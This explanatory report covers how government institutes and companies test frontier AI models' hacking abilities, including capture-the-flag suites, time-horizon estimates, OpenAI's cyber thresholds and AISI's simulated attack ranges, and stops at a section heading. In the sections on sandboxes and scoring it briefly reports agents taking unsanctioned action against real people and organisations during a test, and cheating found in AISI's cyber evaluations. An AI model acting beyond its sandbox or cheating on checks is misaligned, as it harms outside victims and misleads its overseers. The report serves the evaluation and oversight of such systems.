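# Government and third-party evaluations of frontier AI models' cyber capabilities

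## What the tests measure and who runs them

Evaluations of AI models' cyber capabilities test how well a model can find flaws in software, turn them into working attacks and break into networks. Government institutes, private companies and the models' developers run these tests, normally in closed environments where there is no real victim. They test frontier models, the most capable current general-purpose systems, built by companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The skills are dual-use, since someone who can find a flaw can either repair it or use it in an attack. Governments want the results to judge threats to national security, and developers use them to decide how tightly to restrict a model before releasing it.

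### Finding a flaw, exploiting it, crossing a network

A vulnerability is a flaw in software or a system that an attacker could use. Finding one takes careful reading of code or patient probing of a running program. Someone has to check each vulnerability a model reports, because some will be false positives, where no vulnerability exists. To do damage with a real vulnerability, an attacker needs an exploit, which is a working attack that uses it. Many real flaws never yield a serious exploit, because other protections block the attack or because the flaw only crashes the program. The most severe outcome is arbitrary code execution, in which the attacker can run any program on the target.

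Even then the attacker may hold only one machine. Breaking into an organisation means going on from there, often through dozens of steps, some of which need no exploit, only a weak password or a careless setting. A model has to keep track of what it has learned and recover from dead ends. It can be good at single steps and still fail to complete a long attack, because small weaknesses add up. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) uses a simulated corporate attack of 32 steps. A model that got each step right 95% of the time, with no second chances, would finish the whole chain with probability 0.95³², or about 19%. Real models can retry, so this figure is only an illustration.

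A model that can complete a simulated network attack may still be poor at developing exploits. In July 2026, AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), published a joint test of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Kimi K3 completed a simulated network attack in one of its attempts, according to the technology news site TechInformed. But on ExploitBench, a benchmark (a standard set of tasks) for exploit development, it did not achieve arbitrary code execution on any of 41 tasks, while the strongest comparison models did so on an average of 20.

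ExploitBench measures whether a model can build an exploit "given a vulnerability", as CAISI puts it, so a perfect score doesn't show whether the model could have found the flaw unaided. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports a score of 100% on ExploitBench for a model the company later released as GPT-6 Astra. It also reports assessments in which experts tested the model against a browser and an operating system that were both hardened, meaning that their makers had protected them well. Astra found zero-days, which are vulnerabilities unknown to those who maintain the software, and turned them into working exploits. This result is much stronger evidence of what Astra can do to well-protected software than its ExploitBench score.

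### The testers, their access and their interests

The British government set up AISI in 2023. By December 2025, when it published its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the institute had studied more than 30 frontier systems. Developers give it access to their models by voluntary agreement, often before release. It works this way with Anthropic and OpenAI, and has announced similar collaborations with Google DeepMind and Microsoft. It sells nothing and has no model of its own to promote. It withholds the details of its high-risk tasks to prevent misuse, which is reasonable, but outsiders therefore cannot rerun those tests and must take much of its work on trust.

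CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the US Department of Commerce. It began as the US AI Safety Institute and in autumn 2026 became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. Its earlier evaluations carry the older initials. Anthropic and OpenAI signed agreements with it in August 2024, according to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI followed in May 2026. NIST said in its announcement, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, that the center had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. Developers frequently provide versions with reduced safeguards or none, and the agreements allow for work in classified settings.

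NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes a mandate for CAISI that goes beyond measurement. The centre is to compare American systems with those of adversaries, resist foreign regulation it considers burdensome, and help secure US dominance of international standards. This mandate gives it a stake in how Chinese models compare with American ones. That is not a reason to discard its results, and a joint test with the British institute carries some extra weight because a second government endorsed it.

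A White House official said the administration had settled the details of voluntary tests of models' hacking ability, Reuters reported in August 2026 (Rozen, *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*). The official did not immediately describe the metrics or say how the results would be reported.

Private testers are a more mixed group. Irregular, a company that specialises in the security testing of AI models, worked with AISI on a study of how much computing power an evaluation should allow. Testing companies depend on contracts, and their natural customers are the developers whose models they grade and the governments that worry about those models. This can give them reasons to understate or overstate risks, since a harsh verdict may annoy a client, while an alarming one increases demand for tests. Scale AI, a larger company that builds testing infrastructure,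 is a clear example of the commercial interest. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reports that when Scale published a chemistry benchmark under a research agreement with CAISI, its head of policy said the company could build such tests for any other field the government cared about.

Security firms and consultancies, including Booz Allen, also publish tests. Without a special agreement, they have the same access as any other customer. They can download open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can run and modify, or pay for closed-weight models, which are available only through the developer's service with the usual restrictions on. Those restrictions can make a model refuse a task, and the refusal can look like a lack of skill. A firm may also have a commercial interest in the result. If it sells software built around a model, a finding that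 cheap models do nearly as well as expensive ones when the software is good also promotes its product. Such a finding can still be true, and the useful check is whether the firm has published enough for others to repeat the test.

### From conversations to simulated networks

In 2023, testers mostly evaluated models by chatting with them. A specialist asked about a security problem and judged whether the answer would help an attacker. Automatically marked question sets made this faster, and AISI still lists them among its methods. But a conversation mainly shows what a model knows about hacking, rather than whether it can hack.

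A capture-the-flag (CTF) task is a self-contained exercise that a model solves by breaking into a target and retrieving a hidden string, the flag. Security specialists have long trained on these tasks. In April 2024 AISI released Inspect, its evaluation software, for free, and a month later it published its first technical results, which included cyber tests. AISI sorts its tasks by the experience a human would need. In late 2023 models solved fewer than 9% of the apprentice-level tasks. Two years later the best models solved half, and one had completed an expert-level task. CAISI relied on two public collections, Cybench and CVE-Bench, to test the cyber capabilities of Kimi K2 Thinking, the predecessor of Kimi K3.

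A CTF task usually ends once the model has the flag, so testers turned to cyber ranges, simulated networks in which a model must carry out an attack of many steps. Models did poorly at first. On a nine-flag range in AISI's trends report, they were getting better at capturing the easiest of the first three flags but rarely captured the other two, even when AISI tested each separately. Early in 2026, AISI tested seven models on two ranges. That April, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete one, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the second.

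### How an evaluation runs

Testers need access to the model, ideally before release, when the results can still affect what the developer does. They also need its cyber safeguards turned off, meaning the refusal training, filters and monitoring that limit a model's help with attacks. In the Kimi K3 comparison, CAISI and AISI tested the American closed-weight models with their system-level safeguards disabled, so that refusals would not lower the scores. The scores therefore measure what the models are capable of, and a criminal with an ordinary subscription would get less out of them because the public versions have those safeguards on. The difference is smaller for open-weight models, because anyone who has the weights can cheaply remove the trained refusals.

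Next the tester connects the model to a scaffold, the software around it that provides tools, memory and a working loop. A model alone only produces text, but with a scaffold it can run a command, read the output and decide what to try next. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), from the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA, describes an AI agent as typically at least one model plus scaffolding software that equips it with tools. Testers also work on elicitation, which means drawing out a model's best performance. AISI once spent two weeks improving a scaffold on practice tasks, changing the model's instructions, its tools and the way the agent handled long jobs. The same model then scored nearly 10 percentage points higher on AISI's cyber development tasks. A low score can therefore be partly due to poor elicitation, and AISI accepts that it may generally underestimate what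 models can do.

The model works inside a sandbox, a closed-off computing environment whose security matters more as models improve. In 2026 AISI disclosed that agents in one of its routine cyber evaluations had taken sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. It has since changed the security of its test environment and says there is more work to do.

The token budget is the maximum amount of text a model may read and write in one attempt, measured in tokens, which are pieces of text on average somewhat shorter than an English word. AISI has allowed 2.5 million tokens per attempt on its narrow tasks, which cover skills such as vulnerability research and cryptography, and up to 100 million on a range. The budget is a proxy for computing used, and therefore for money spent. Models often get further with a larger budget, so scores from tests with different budgets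 are hard to compare.

Testers repeat each task because a model may solve it on one attempt and fail on another. AISI gave models five attempts at each of 70 narrow tasks in one comparison and ten attempts per task in most of its trends report. Range runs are long and expensive, so testers do fewer of them. AISI averaged results over ten runs per model for Mythos Preview and two rival models at the full 100 million tokens, but over only five for some older models. With five runs, one lucky attempt changes the average a lot.

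The score also depends on how the tester counts repeated attempts. A model with an average success rate of 20% has about a 67% chance (1 − 0.8⁵) of succeeding at least once in five independent attempts. The average is the better guide to reliability, but an attacker who can easily try again may care more about the chance of succeeding at least once.

Scoring is simple for a CTF task, where software checks whether the model returned the right string. On a range the tester counts completed steps, so that a model which gets halfway earns credit for it. ExploitBench grades progress through 16 stages, with arbitrary code execution at the top. To put several benchmarks on one scale, CAISI borrows from Item Response Theory, a method from educational testing that estimates the ability of each test-taker and the difficulty of each question together. In the simplest version of the theory, a model of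 ability θ solves a task of difficulty b with probability

1 / (1 + e^−(θ − b)).

When a model's ability equals a task's difficulty, its chance of success is 50%. One more unit of ability raises that to about 73%. Models can be placed on the same scale even if they did not all attempt the same tasks. This was useful for Kimi K3, whose hosting arrangements allowed only some of the tests. However, the scale depends on the model of difficulty being roughly right, and a single number can hide an uneven profile like Kimi K3's.

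An automated score isn't always final. In July 2026 AISI reported that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations, so testers also read transcripts of what a model did to reach its answer.

### OpenAI's High and Critical thresholds

Interpreting a score requires knowing what level would be dangerous. OpenAI defines such levels in its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a revision of the version it first published in December 2023. The framework addresses severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. It sets two thresholds for cybersecurity, and a model can cross either one in two ways.

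OpenAI rates a model's cyber capability as High if the model removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations. It may do this by "automating end-to-end cyber operations against reasonably hardened targets", or by automating the discovery and exploitation of vulnerabilities that matter in real operations. OpenAI then requires strong security controls, safeguards against misuse before it releases the model externally, and safeguards against the model's own misbehaviour before it uses the model internally at large scale.

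The Critical threshold is much higher. A model reaches it if, with tools but no human intervention, it can find zero-days of every severity level and turn them into working exploits in "many hardened real-world critical systems". A model also reaches it if it can devise and carry out new strategies for whole attacks on hardened targets, given only a broad goal. Under the 2025 text, OpenAI must halt further development of such a model until it has specified adequate safeguards and security controls.

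The two routes involve different kinds of skill. The first requires finding vulnerabilities and writing exploits, and the second requires carrying out complete attacks, so cyber range results are mostly relevant to the second. ExploitBench tests only the exploit-writing half of the first, since it supplies the vulnerability. Words such as "reasonably", "many" and "hardened" are not quantified, and no benchmark score triggers a threshold by itself. An internal Safety Advisory Group weighs the evidence and makes recommendations, and OpenAI's leadership decides, so the company judges its own product.

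OpenAI first released a model that it treated as High in cybersecurity in February 2026. On 7 August, *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that OpenAI could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical threshold. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the company had concluded by 1 September that Astra met the threshold, the first of its models to do so, and released it two days later after judging the new safeguards sufficient. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI promised to revise its rulebook so that safeguards cover training as well as release.

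## The UK's graded hacking tasks and the time-horizon estimate

AISI tracks cyber capability mainly through a suite of capture-the-flag tasks that it grades by difficulty. It calls them narrow tasks because each one tests particular skills and doesn't require the model to move through a larger network. It uses the results to calculate a model's success rate at each difficulty level and its time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in human expert time, that the model completes with a stated reliability.

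### The tasks and their four levels

The skills include vulnerability research and exploitation, web exploitation, cryptography and reverse engineering (working out what a program does without its source code). The full suite had 96 tasks in July 2026, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. The institute uses 70 of them for comparisons with older models.

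| Level | Experience a person would typically need | Tasks in the 70-task subset |
|---|---|---|
| Technical non-expert | A technical background, such as a data analyst's, but little cybersecurity | 18 |
| Apprentice | 1–3 years in cybersecurity | 25 |
| Practitioner | 3–10 years | 19 |
| Expert | More than 10 years | 8 |

The labels and task counts have changed slightly over time. In its December 2025 trends report, AISI described the apprentice level as less than one year of experience. Its test of GPT-5.5 used 95 tasks, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) uses a version with 71 tasks. Scores from different publications are therefore only roughly comparable, even with the same label.

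A model gets no credit for partial progress on these tasks. In the runs that McFadyen and colleagues analysed, a model received feedback on whether it had completed the task, but not on partial progress, and could continue if it hadn't finished. Attackers are in a fairly similar position, since they can usually tell when they have broken into a system.

### Expert-level results

Until April 2025, no model could complete an expert-level task. A year later, Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. The model had five attempts at each task and up to 50 million tokens per attempt. AISI allowed only 2.5 million on the two easier levels, so the success rates for easy and hard tasks were measured with different token budgets.

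OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did about as well as Mythos Preview on AISI's hardest tasks. Digital Today, a South Korean technology news site, reported that GPT-5.5 scored 71.4% and Mythos Preview 68.6% in the same AISI comparison.

The 2.8-point gap in the GPT-5.5 comparison is too small to show which model is better. The 70-task subset has eight expert tasks with five attempts at each, so each of the 40 attempts counts for 2.5 percentage points. The GPT-5.5 comparison used the larger suite, which may have more expert tasks, but a 2.8-point gap would still amount to only a few attempts. Mythos Preview's own score differed by more than that between the two reports, which could be due to a slightly different set of tasks or new runs.

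The results also depend on which version of Mythos Preview AISI tested. Anthropic gave the institute two checkpoints, or saved versions, and McFadyen and colleagues note that the first evaluation used the older one. The 68.6% probably belongs to the older checkpoint too, because no model had completed AISI's second cyber range when the GPT-5.5 results came out, and the newer checkpoint later did. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?*, by the research group Epoch AI, similarly describes an early version that is very close to GPT-5.5 in cyber ability and a later one that is much better at developing exploits. Scores on many of the benchmarks first used to compare the later version with GPT-5.5 were near the maximum, which left little room for a difference to appear.

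McFadyen and colleagues looked at ten models from April 2025 to April 2026. They counted a task as within a model's reach if the model solved it in at least two of five attempts, so a single lucky success did not count. Newer models had more tasks within reach, with the largest gains on hard tasks. They also solved the tasks within their reach more consistently and with fewer tokens.

Newer models have improved on average, but not on every task. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, a mid-2026 study that also covers other fields, reports that they did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10–30% of tasks, depending on the suite.

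### From success rates to a time horizon

GPT-5.5 solved one reverse-engineering task that could take a human expert about 12 hours. The model needed 10 minutes and 22 seconds, Digital Today reported. A time-horizon estimate still counts this as a 12-hour task, because difficulty is measured by how long a human would take, not by the model's speed.

The method comes from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit that tests AI models, largely on software engineering. It requires knowing how long each task takes a human. AISI timed experts on more than a third of its tasks and used expert estimates for the rest, according to its *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026). For the time horizons in its December 2025 report, AISI had used only estimates.

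The next step is to fit a curve to each model's results, showing how its success rate falls as tasks get longer. The usual choice is a logistic curve, which appears in METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) as

p = 1 / (1 + e^−β(ln h − ln t)).

Here t is the time a human needs for the task, p is the model's chance of success, and h and β are two numbers that describe the model. The curve has the same shape as the one in CAISI's Item Response Theory scale, but human time fixes the difficulty of each task in advance. The formula simplifies to

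p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β).

When t equals h, the chance of success is 50%, so h is the model's 50% time horizon. The slope β determines how quickly success drops off on either side of it. Setting p to 0.8 and solving for t gives the 80% horizon:

80% horizon = h × (1/4)^(1/β).

If a model has a 50% horizon of four hours, its 80% horizon is one hour when β is 1 and two hours when β is 2, because a higher β makes the curve steeper. The 80% horizon is always shorter because it requires a higher success rate. METR chooses the values of h and β that make the model's observed successes and failures most probable, giving less weight to each task from a large family of similar tasks.

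In the mid-2026 study, AISI describes its fit as "a penalised-logistic fit to token-censored success rates" but gives no formula. "Token-censored" presumably means that a success counts only if the model achieved it within the token budget. A penalised fit adds a term that discourages certain parameter values, usually to stop the curve from taking an extreme shape when there is little data.

AISI's penalty could affect its estimates considerably. METR's model had one until March 2026, when METR decided it was a mistake and removed it. It had made every curve slightly too flat, which lowered every model's 80% horizon and raised the 50% horizons of the strongest models. Removing it cut some recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%. If AISI's penalty also flattens the curves, its 80% horizons will be somewhat too low, but nobody can work out by how much without knowing the penalty's form and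 strength.

AISI focuses on the 80% horizon and allows 2.5 million tokens per task. With this cap, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 has a horizon of 16 minutes, meaning AISI would expect it to succeed 80% of the time at tasks that take an expert 16 minutes, provided they resemble those in the suite. The cap keeps results comparable over time, but it also lowers the horizon, since longer tasks generally take more tokens and models are more likely to run out before finishing them. AISI uses the cap anyway because success rates without it are too high to calculate a horizon.

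The time a task takes humans explains only part of how hard it is for a model, so a model's chance of success can vary widely among tasks of similar length. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-5, whose 50% horizon on software tasks was about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

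### Doubling times of 8 and 4.7 months

AISI plots the horizons of the strongest models against time and fits an exponential curve. In November 2025 it estimated that both the 50% and the 80% horizon were doubling every 8 months, or growing about 2.8-fold a year. By February 2026 it estimated that the 80% horizon had been doubling every 4.7 months since late 2024, when reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering, appeared. That is growth of about 5.9-fold a year.

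A series of models that starts with a one-hour time horizon would reach 8 hours after two years at the slower rate and about 34 hours at the faster one.

AISI's December 2025 chart went back to 2023, whereas the February estimate leaves out the slower period before reasoning models. AISI also presented the eight-month doubling time in December as an upper bound, so it already thought the true figure might be shorter. The change in the estimate therefore does not show that growth suddenly sped up between November and February.

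The 4.7-month estimate also rests on a small number of models. When AISI left out each model in turn, the doubling time stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months, equivalent to growth of between about 5.3-fold and 7.6-fold a year. This check doesn't test the choice of tasks, which may well be the larger source of uncertainty. METR considers task selection more important than any statistical decision in estimating its own horizons.

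If AISI had overestimated the length of every task by half, every model's horizon would be too long by the same factor, but the doubling time would not change. Errors that are proportionally larger for long tasks would distort the doubling time. METR found that 80% of its individual human timings were within about a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of its estimates were within a factor of four. With that much noise, several of the tasks listed as longest are probably shorter than listed. METR expects this to inflate the 50% horizons of the strongest models and to lower 80% horizons generally.

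Studies of other tasks have found similar rates. Using METR's data on software engineering, AISI calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months for the 80% horizon since late 2024, or 4 months with Mythos Preview included. In METR's earlier and longer series, which *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) revisits, time horizons doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. Lyptus Research, an AI safety firm, applied the same method to offensive cybersecurity with the help of ten professional security experts. It found a doubling time of 5.7 months since 2024, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*.

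| Estimate | Tasks | Period | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, November 2025 | Cyber | From 2023 | 8 months | 2.8-fold |
| AISI, February 2026 | Cyber | From late 2024 | 4.7 months | 5.9-fold |
| AISI, from METR's data | Software | From late 2024 | 4.2 months | 7.2-fold |
| METR, original series | Software | 2019–2025 | 7 months | 3.3-fold |
| Lyptus Research, in The Decoder | Cyber | From 2019 | 9.8 months | 2.3-fold |
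| Lyptus Research, in The Decoder | Cyber | From 2024 | 5.7 months | 4.3-fold |

The agreement is reassuring, but the three estimates are not fully independent, because all three groups use METR's method and test many of the same models, and METR's software suite contains some cybersecurity tasks. Still, the faster growth since 2024 is very unlikely to come from a peculiarity of AISI's private tasks, because it also appears in the other two sets. The growth rates agree more closely than the horizons themselves, which depend heavily on the tasks, the token budget and the required success rate. Lyptus estimated a 50% horizon of roughly three hours for Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex, with a budget of two million tokens. METR's 50% estimate for Opus 4.6 on software tasks was 12 hours.

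### The shortage of long tasks

Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, both from April 2026, were far above the trend. Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, had a 16-minute horizon, and seven months of growth at the February rate would have raised that to roughly 45 minutes. The trend line was probably somewhat higher, since Sonnet 4.5 wasn't the strongest cyber model at the time. But the new models almost always solved tasks that take an expert eight hours or more.

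The suite has only six tasks of that length, and the longest takes 12 hours. The newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt within the 2.5-million-token cap. GPT-5.5 solved five of them on every attempt, and it solved the sixth on every attempt once AISI removed the cap.

These results explain why both models broke the trend and why nobody can say by how much. A tester can only locate the point where a model's success rate falls to 80% by using tasks long enough for the model to fail fairly often. If it never fails on the long tasks, a larger value of h always fits those results better, so those tasks put no upper limit on h. This is why AISI's error bars for the two models extend so far upwards. According to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*, the scale on AISI's chart runs to four days, eight times the length of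 the longest task.

Six tasks are also too few to judge reliability precisely. A model that can solve 80% of all eight-hour hacking tasks and always fails the rest would have about a 26% chance (0.8⁶) of a perfect score on six randomly chosen ones. A perfect score is therefore decent evidence of a high success rate at that length, but it can't distinguish a rate of 80% from one of 95%. AISI adds that it has only a few human timings for these six tasks.

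Failures on shorter tasks hold the estimate down. GPT-5.5 failed more than a quarter of its attempts at the expert level but solved nearly all the longest tasks, so most of those failures must have come on tasks that a human would finish in under eight hours. Such failures flatten the fitted curve. When METR altered its data for Opus 4.6 so that the model passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, the curve became steeper. As a result, the 80% horizon nearly doubled, to over two hours, but the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the model's record was strictly better.

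METR has reached the same ceiling, even with more long tasks. Its suite has 31 tasks of eight hours or more, though METR had timed humans on only five of them. When METR added an early version of Mythos Preview to its results in May 2026, it also added a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current suite. A few tasks can change such an estimate a lot. Leaving out the tasks whose text is public cut Opus 4.6's 50% horizon from about 12 hours to 7 hours and 11 minutes. METR attributed almost all of the drop to a few machine-learning research tasks on which the model did unusually well. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks.

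In the mid-2026 study, AISI estimated frontier models' 80% time horizon at roughly 2 hours with a budget of 2.5 million tokens and roughly 14 hours with 50 million. For models from the preceding year, the trend was also about 60% steeper with the larger budget. If the same difference applied to the February estimate, the doubling time would shrink from 4.7 months to about 2.9, although AISI has not published such a figure.

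The 14-hour horizon is longer than any task in the suite as AISI described it in May, so AISI must have extended the curve beyond the data. The two-hour horizon looks low for models that had just solved every long task, or all but one, with the same budget. Perhaps AISI read it from a trend line through many models, or failures on shorter tasks lowered it.

By late October 2026 AISI had published no further post on time horizons, although OpenAI had since released GPT-6 Astra. A new estimate would need more tasks that take experts days, and enough paid experts working through them to get reliable timings. The existing suite still works well for weaker models, and in July AISI used the 70-task subset to measure how far open-weight models trail closed ones.

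## Two simulated networks, The Last Ones and Cooling Tower

AISI built two cyber ranges to test whether a model can combine the skills tested in capture-the-flag tasks in one long attack. The Last Ones simulates an attack on a company's network, and Cooling Tower simulates one on an industrial control system, the computer equipment that runs physical machinery. In March 2026 no model had finished either range. By August at least five had finished The Last Ones, and one had finished both.

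### Layout and scoring

The Last Ones has about 20 hosts (computers and servers) in four subnets (separate parts of the network). The model starts without any login details and has to reach a protected database, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. The attack has 32 steps, from initial reconnaissance of the network to full takeover, and involves common weaknesses. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5, the safety report published with the model, mentions unpatched software, misconfigurations and reused login details. A security company that also sells such environments helped AISI design and build the ranges, according to SpecterOps' *Cyber Ranges for AI*.

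Cooling Tower has only seven steps, but it has been harder for models than The Last Ones. It combines ordinary IT systems with operational technology (OT), the hardware and software that control physical equipment. A model can therefore fail without reaching that equipment.

For each model, AISI reports the average number of steps completed across all attempts and the number of attempts that reached the end. Its charts for The Last Ones also mark the significant points in the attack as nine milestones, M1 to M9.

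TechInformed explains that the steps are checkpoints in a largely sequential chain, so a model usually has to complete one before it can attempt the next. One hard step can stop a model that might have managed several later ones. AISI adds that a stalled run doesn't show whether the model lacks the hacking skill for that step or is unable to keep a long plan going.

The steps also differ a lot in size. In the best run in the first study of the two ranges, Folkerts and colleagues' *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* (2026), a model completed 22 of the 32 steps, or 69%. The researchers estimated that those steps would take a human expert about 6 of the 14 hours needed for the whole range, or 43%. That is roughly 16 minutes for each completed step and 48 minutes for each of the remaining ten. A model that averages 16 steps has therefore done well under half of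 the work, measured in expert time.

Since April 2026, AISI has estimated that The Last Ones would take a human 20 hours rather than 14, without explaining the revision. Neither estimate affects the scores.

### The first seven models

Folkerts and colleagues tested seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. With 10 million tokens per attempt, the oldest, OpenAI's GPT-4o, completed an average of 1.7 steps of The Last Ones, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, averaged 9.8. Each generation did better than its predecessor with the same token budget.

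Larger budgets helped too. Going from 10 million to 100 million tokens increased the number of completed steps by up to 59%, and the researchers saw no plateau. They describe the gains as log-linear, which means that each tenfold increase in tokens adds about the same number of steps:

average steps = a + b × log₁₀(tokens).

The values of a and b differ between models. For Opus 4.6 they can be estimated, because AISI later reported that the model averaged 16 steps at 100 million tokens. The rise from 9.8 to 16 steps makes b about 6, so doubling the token budget would add a little under two steps.

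At six steps per tenfold increase in tokens, Opus 4.6 would need more than 400 times as many tokens to get from an average of 16 steps to all 32, even if the later steps were no harder than the earlier ones. But the first tenfold increase is affordable and, as Folkerts and colleagues point out, requires no particular technical skill from the person running the model. AISI puts the price of a 100-million-token run with Opus 4.6 at roughly $85.

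The claim that there was no plateau is well supported up to 10 million tokens, but the evidence is thinner beyond that. According to the notes to AISI's April chart, which seems to include the same seven models, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 3.7 never had more than 10 million tokens. Four of the other five models had only five runs each at 100 million, compared with 10 or 15 at 10 million.

On Cooling Tower, the most recent models averaged between 1.2 and 1.4 of the seven steps, and no run got past the third. Earlier models had not reliably completed any steps.

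### Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5

In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview solved The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts, each limited to 100 million tokens. AISI reported that it averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6, the next best model. By the estimate above, Opus 4.6 would have needed about ten times as many tokens to complete six more steps.

Mythos Preview's results varied widely between attempts. Its three complete runs account for 96 of the roughly 220 steps it completed in total, so its seven unsuccessful attempts averaged only about 18 steps, not much more than a typical run of Opus 4.6. Much of its lead came from the three attempts in which it got past the hard later steps and finished.

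Mythos Preview did not complete Cooling Tower. It got stuck in the IT sections, so AISI drew no conclusion about its ability to attack industrial equipment.

A newer checkpoint of the model did better a few weeks later. AISI reported in May that this checkpoint had solved The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower, which no model had completed before, in 3 of 10. According to The Decoder, Anthropic also gave the checkpoint to the partner organisations that had early access to the model, so the April results probably understated the capabilities of the version those partners were using. AISI took the improvement as a reminder that its estimate of what frontier models can do can change with a later version of the same model.

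Sources give three different figures for GPT-5.5's success rate on The Last Ones. OpenAI reported in its system card that the model solved the range in 1 of 10 attempts during AISI's testing before release. Digital Watch and The Decoder both gave 2 of 10 in their coverage of the evaluation AISI published at the end of April. In May, AISI gave 3 of 10 without explaining the increase.

GPT-5.5's average score on expert-level capture-the-flag tasks also rose between the system card and AISI's publication, from 66.7% to 71.4%, while the older GPT-5.4's score stayed at 52.4%. This suggests that the first change came from new AISI results for GPT-5.5 specifically, from either extra runs or a different checkpoint. OpenAI had given AISI two checkpoints, one representative of the launch version and one with reduced refusals.

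A different version of the model may explain the second change. In describing AISI's May chart, The Decoder labels OpenAI's curve "GPT-5.5-Cyber", a separate version for which OpenAI was discussing early access with the EU. AISI itself writes only "GPT-5.5", so this explanation is uncertain. Chance could also account for all three figures if they come from separate sets of runs. A model with a constant success rate of 20% would score exactly 1 of 10 about 27% of the time, 2 of 10 about 30% of the time and 3 of 10 about 20% of the time.

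By the summer, four publicly released closed-weight models had completed The Last Ones, according to UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). The best two succeeded in 6 and 7 of 10 attempts, while the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K3 succeeded in 1 of 10. The most capable American models averaged 28.5 steps. If that average refers to the two models with 6 and 7 successes, their failed attempts reached about step 22 on average, four steps further than Mythos Preview's failed attempts in April.

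### What ten attempts can settle

Ten attempts give only a rough idea of a model's success rate. The usual way to express the uncertainty is a 95% confidence interval, a range calculated by a method that captures the true rate at least 95% of the time. For 3 successes in 10, the lower end is the rate p at which a model would have only a 2.5% chance of succeeding three times or more:

P(3 or more successes in 10) = 0.025, which gives p ≈ 0.07.

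The upper end is the rate at which it would have only a 2.5% chance of succeeding three times or fewer:

P(3 or fewer successes in 10) = 0.025, which gives p ≈ 0.65.

So a model that scores 3 in 10 could have a true success rate anywhere from 1 in 15 to 2 in 3. The same calculation gives similarly wide intervals for the other published results.

| Model | Range | Solved | 95% interval for the true rate |
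|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, older checkpoint | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 | 7–65% |
| Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 | 26–88% |
| Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 | 7–65% |
| GPT-5.5, system card | The Last Ones | 1 of 10 | 0.3–45% |
| GPT-5.5, end of April | The Last Ones | 2 of 10 | 3–56% |
| GPT-5.5, May | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 | 7–65% |
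| Best closed-weight model by summer 2026 | The Last Ones | 7 of 10 | 35–93% |

These intervals assume that the attempts are independent and have the same chance of success. They account only for chance variation between attempts and leave open the much larger question of how the model would do on a different network.

The increase from 3 to 6 successes between the two Mythos Preview checkpoints could be due to chance. If both checkpoints were equally good, nine successes in 20 attempts would still split at least this unevenly about 37% of the time. A real improvement is more likely given that the newer checkpoint solved Cooling Tower, which the older one had not, and that Epoch AI separately found the later version much better at developing exploits.

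AISI would need roughly 40 attempts per checkpoint to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference between success rates of 30% and 60%. A run with Opus 4.6 costs $85, so 80 runs for two checkpoints would cost $6,800. If Mythos Preview cost five times as much, a possibility The Decoder mentions, the total would be about $34,000. That seems affordable for a government institute, but long runs also take up testers' time, and the period before a model's release is short.

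Repeated failures also don't prove that a model can't complete a range. GPT-5.4 never finished The Last Ones in ten runs at the full budget, but a model with a 10% success rate would fail ten times in a row about 35% of the time. GPT-5.3-Codex had only five runs. The order in which models first completed the range therefore depends partly on luck, and being first is a weaker distinction than a large difference in average steps. Averages make better use of expensive runs because every attempt contributes, including failed ones.

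Even a few successes show that the model can complete the attack. If its true success rate were only 7%, the lower end of the confidence interval for 3 successes in 10 attempts, an attacker would still have about an even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts, as long as nobody noticed the failures.

### A network that nobody defends

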